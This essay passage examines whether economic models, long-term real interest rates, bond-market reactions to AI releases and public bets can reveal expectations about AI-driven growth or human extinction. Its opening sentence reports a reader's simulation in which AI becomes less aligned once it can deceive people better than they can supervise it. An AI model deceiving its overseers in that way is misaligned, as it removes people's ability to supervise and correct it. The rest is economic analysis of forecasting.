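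Another reader built a simple simulation in which AI first becomes better aligned with human wishes, then rapidly becomes less aligned once it can deceive people better than they can supervise it. According to the reader, Cowen agreed that the simulation was interesting but not actual evidence. A third reader proposed checking whether such a model implied that AI should have destroyed humanity in 1982. Cole and Curnow had tested World3 in much the same way, by starting it in 1850, and got a collapse by 1970.

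Cowen's claim was too sweeping, because economists had already modeled the choice between growth and extinction. Chow and colleagues cite a 2020 model by Aschenbrenner, for example, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) later examined scenarios of extinction and growth together. But a model can take the risk as given and work out how much of it society should accept, as Jones did, without providing the explanation Cowen had asked for of how AI would kill everyone.

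Nordhaus criticized Forrester's model and Cowen demanded one from AI researchers, but both wanted a model with explicit assumptions that others could test. Their criticisms therefore don't show that economists would reject any warning. Forrester made his assumptions explicit but did not meet the second requirement, and most writers on AI risk have met neither. The story about the sloths gives some reason to doubt that this standard is reasonable for an event without precedent.

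### What interest rates can reveal about AI

Simon and Ehrlich could look up the price of tin, but no market sells a claim on human extinction that anyone could collect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates instead, meaning interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief reduces the supply of savings and should raise interest rates. In the simplest model,

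r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to having little now and a lot later. The term ρ combines impatience with the yearly chance of death. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The American thirty-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and his co-authors concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy or threaten humanity soon, or else that the market was badly wrong.

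The table uses the same equation to show how much different beliefs should add to the rate, assuming the risk of extinction is spread evenly over the years to 2100.

| Belief | Addition to the real interest rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Growth of 30% a year instead of 2% | 28 |
| Growth of 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% | 1 |
| 25% chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.4 |
| 3% chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.04 |
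| 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.005 |

The test can therefore detect a widespread belief in imminent explosive growth, but it cannot distinguish the AI experts' 3% from the superforecasters' 0.38%. Even the concerned group's 25% would be hard to detect among the other things that move interest rates.

Real rates have risen since 2022. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the thirty-year rate at 2.75%, the highest for more than twenty years but still within the historical range. It was 3.19% on 23 November 2026, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). Morningstar's *What’s Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) attributes part of the year's increase to spending on AI, yet forecasts growth of only 2.1% for 2027. Companies that borrow to build data centers can push up interest rates even if nobody expects explosive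 growth or a catastrophe.

### Do AI advances raise or lower interest rates?

The evidence is stronger for the theory's claim about growth than for its claim about extinction risk. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth. They found almost no studies of interest rates and extinction risk, so they relied on research about individuals. In Malawi, for instance, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. The risk of a catastrophe that leaves survivors could lower rates rather than raise them, because people who fear hardship save more.

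Several economists doubt that even explosive growth would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes Nicholas Decker, who argues that AI could create goods so much better than today's that people would save to buy them later. Chow and colleagues accept this exception in the case of growth but not in the case of extinction, because people can't enjoy new goods after they die.

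The economist Caleb Maresca has found that powerful AI could raise or lower interest rates, depending on the model. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that expecting powerful AI raises rates substantially if each household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth. A year later, in an abstract that Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints, he described a model in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Rates can fall in such a model if the gains go mainly to owners of risky assets, while the households that buy safe bonds expect to become poorer.

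Markets have moved in the opposite direction from what the simple theory predicts. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American bond yields around the dates of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

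In their simplest model, an average release lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Lustig, Kung and Paron offer a more optimistic explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth raises the American government's tax revenue far more than its spending, which makes its debt safer. They estimate that 0.1 points of extra growth a year could lower yields by about 0.7 points. They cite a fall of 0.066 points for the three days around the 17 releases in the study's 2025 version, which on that estimate would need only about 0.01 points of extra growth.

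Similar falls in yields could therefore mean that investors became slightly more pessimistic about growth, slightly more optimistic about it, or less afraid of extinction. The price is public and precise, but economists need a model to interpret it and disagree about which one to use. Halperin defends the test by arguing that growth of 30% would be so extreme that it should overwhelm these complications. That is plausible for most of the complications, but Maresca's second model shows that it need not hold even for growth of 11%.

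### Why a record of survival is weak evidence about extinction

Pessimists Archive quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, asking how many years the world must go on before people who predicted its end admit their reasoning was wrong. This is a fair question about famine. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, billions of others would have known about it, so the absence of such a famine is strong evidence against the forecast.

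If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Suppose one theory puts the risk of extinction at 1% a decade and another at 20%. Humanity has a 90% chance of surviving ten decades under the first theory and an 11% chance under the second, so survival seems to favor the first by about 8 to 1. But only survivors can examine the record, whichever theory is true. If they have to allow for this, their survival favors neither theory, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.

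The survivorship problem weakens the record of failed prophecies as evidence against extinction, but it does not make that record worthless. A patient who wakes up after an operation has some reason to think it was safer than the surgeon feared, even though a dead patient could not have concluded the opposite. Smaller disasters also leave witnesses, and if new technologies often came close to killing everyone, some should already have killed a tenth of humanity. None has.

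A forecast may also fail because people took it seriously. The philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects this explanation for the failed forecasts of the 1970s in Human Progress' *Predictions of the End of the World, Redux* (2025). He points out that population and output kept growing, and that increased food production, not an acceptance of limits, prevented the predicted famines. He is right about *The Limits to Growth*, but his example of the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer shows that people sometimes act on a warning. If AI companies take precautions and nothing terrible happens, it will be hard to tell whether the precautions were necessary.

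### A bet that only one side can win visibly

In January 2017 Yudkowsky made a bet with Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason University. Caplan paid him $100 in advance, because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended. According to *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017), Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans still live on the earth's surface, even if machines hold all the power.

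Caplan called his bet with Yudkowsky mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years. The terms therefore reveal very little about how likely Yudkowsky thought extinction was. If he could have borrowed $100 at a real rate of 2%, he would owe about $129 in 2030 if the world survived, compared with $200 under the bet, and nothing under either if it didn't. The loan would be at least as good for him whatever his estimate of the risk, so profit was evidently not his motive. His stated motive in the terms, not a very serious one, was to use Caplan's record of winning bets to save the world.

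In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) complains that he has never met anyone worried about AI who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. But a person who puts the risk at 20% still sees an 80% chance of having to repay the debt. The blog Strange Loop Canon mentions another common answer, that people who took AI seriously bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and got rich. Those profits support their belief that AI would become valuable, but not the belief that it would kill anyone.

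Either Simon or Ehrlich could have won their bet in public. Yudkowsky wins his bet with Caplan only if humanity is extinct by 2030, and then nobody would be left to acknowledge it. A win for Caplan would be weak evidence, because the argument for extinction does not depend on it happening by then. Someone who gives extinction by 2030 a 10% chance also expects Caplan to win, so a win would favor someone who thinks it impossible by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

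Caplan made a second bet in 2026. He paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030, a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet of the same kind, apparently with the same man, that runs to the end of 2027. Colbourn gave a 90% chance of doom once general AI exists, which he expected within five years, while his opponent put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. Both bets have the same defect as Caplan's first.

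Disagreements about growth are easier to bet on, because someone who correctly predicts a boom will be able to collect. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes his wager with Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, who suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse. Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. One way Karnofsky can win $5,000 is if inflation-adjusted world output reaches at least four times an agreed level by the end of 2044.
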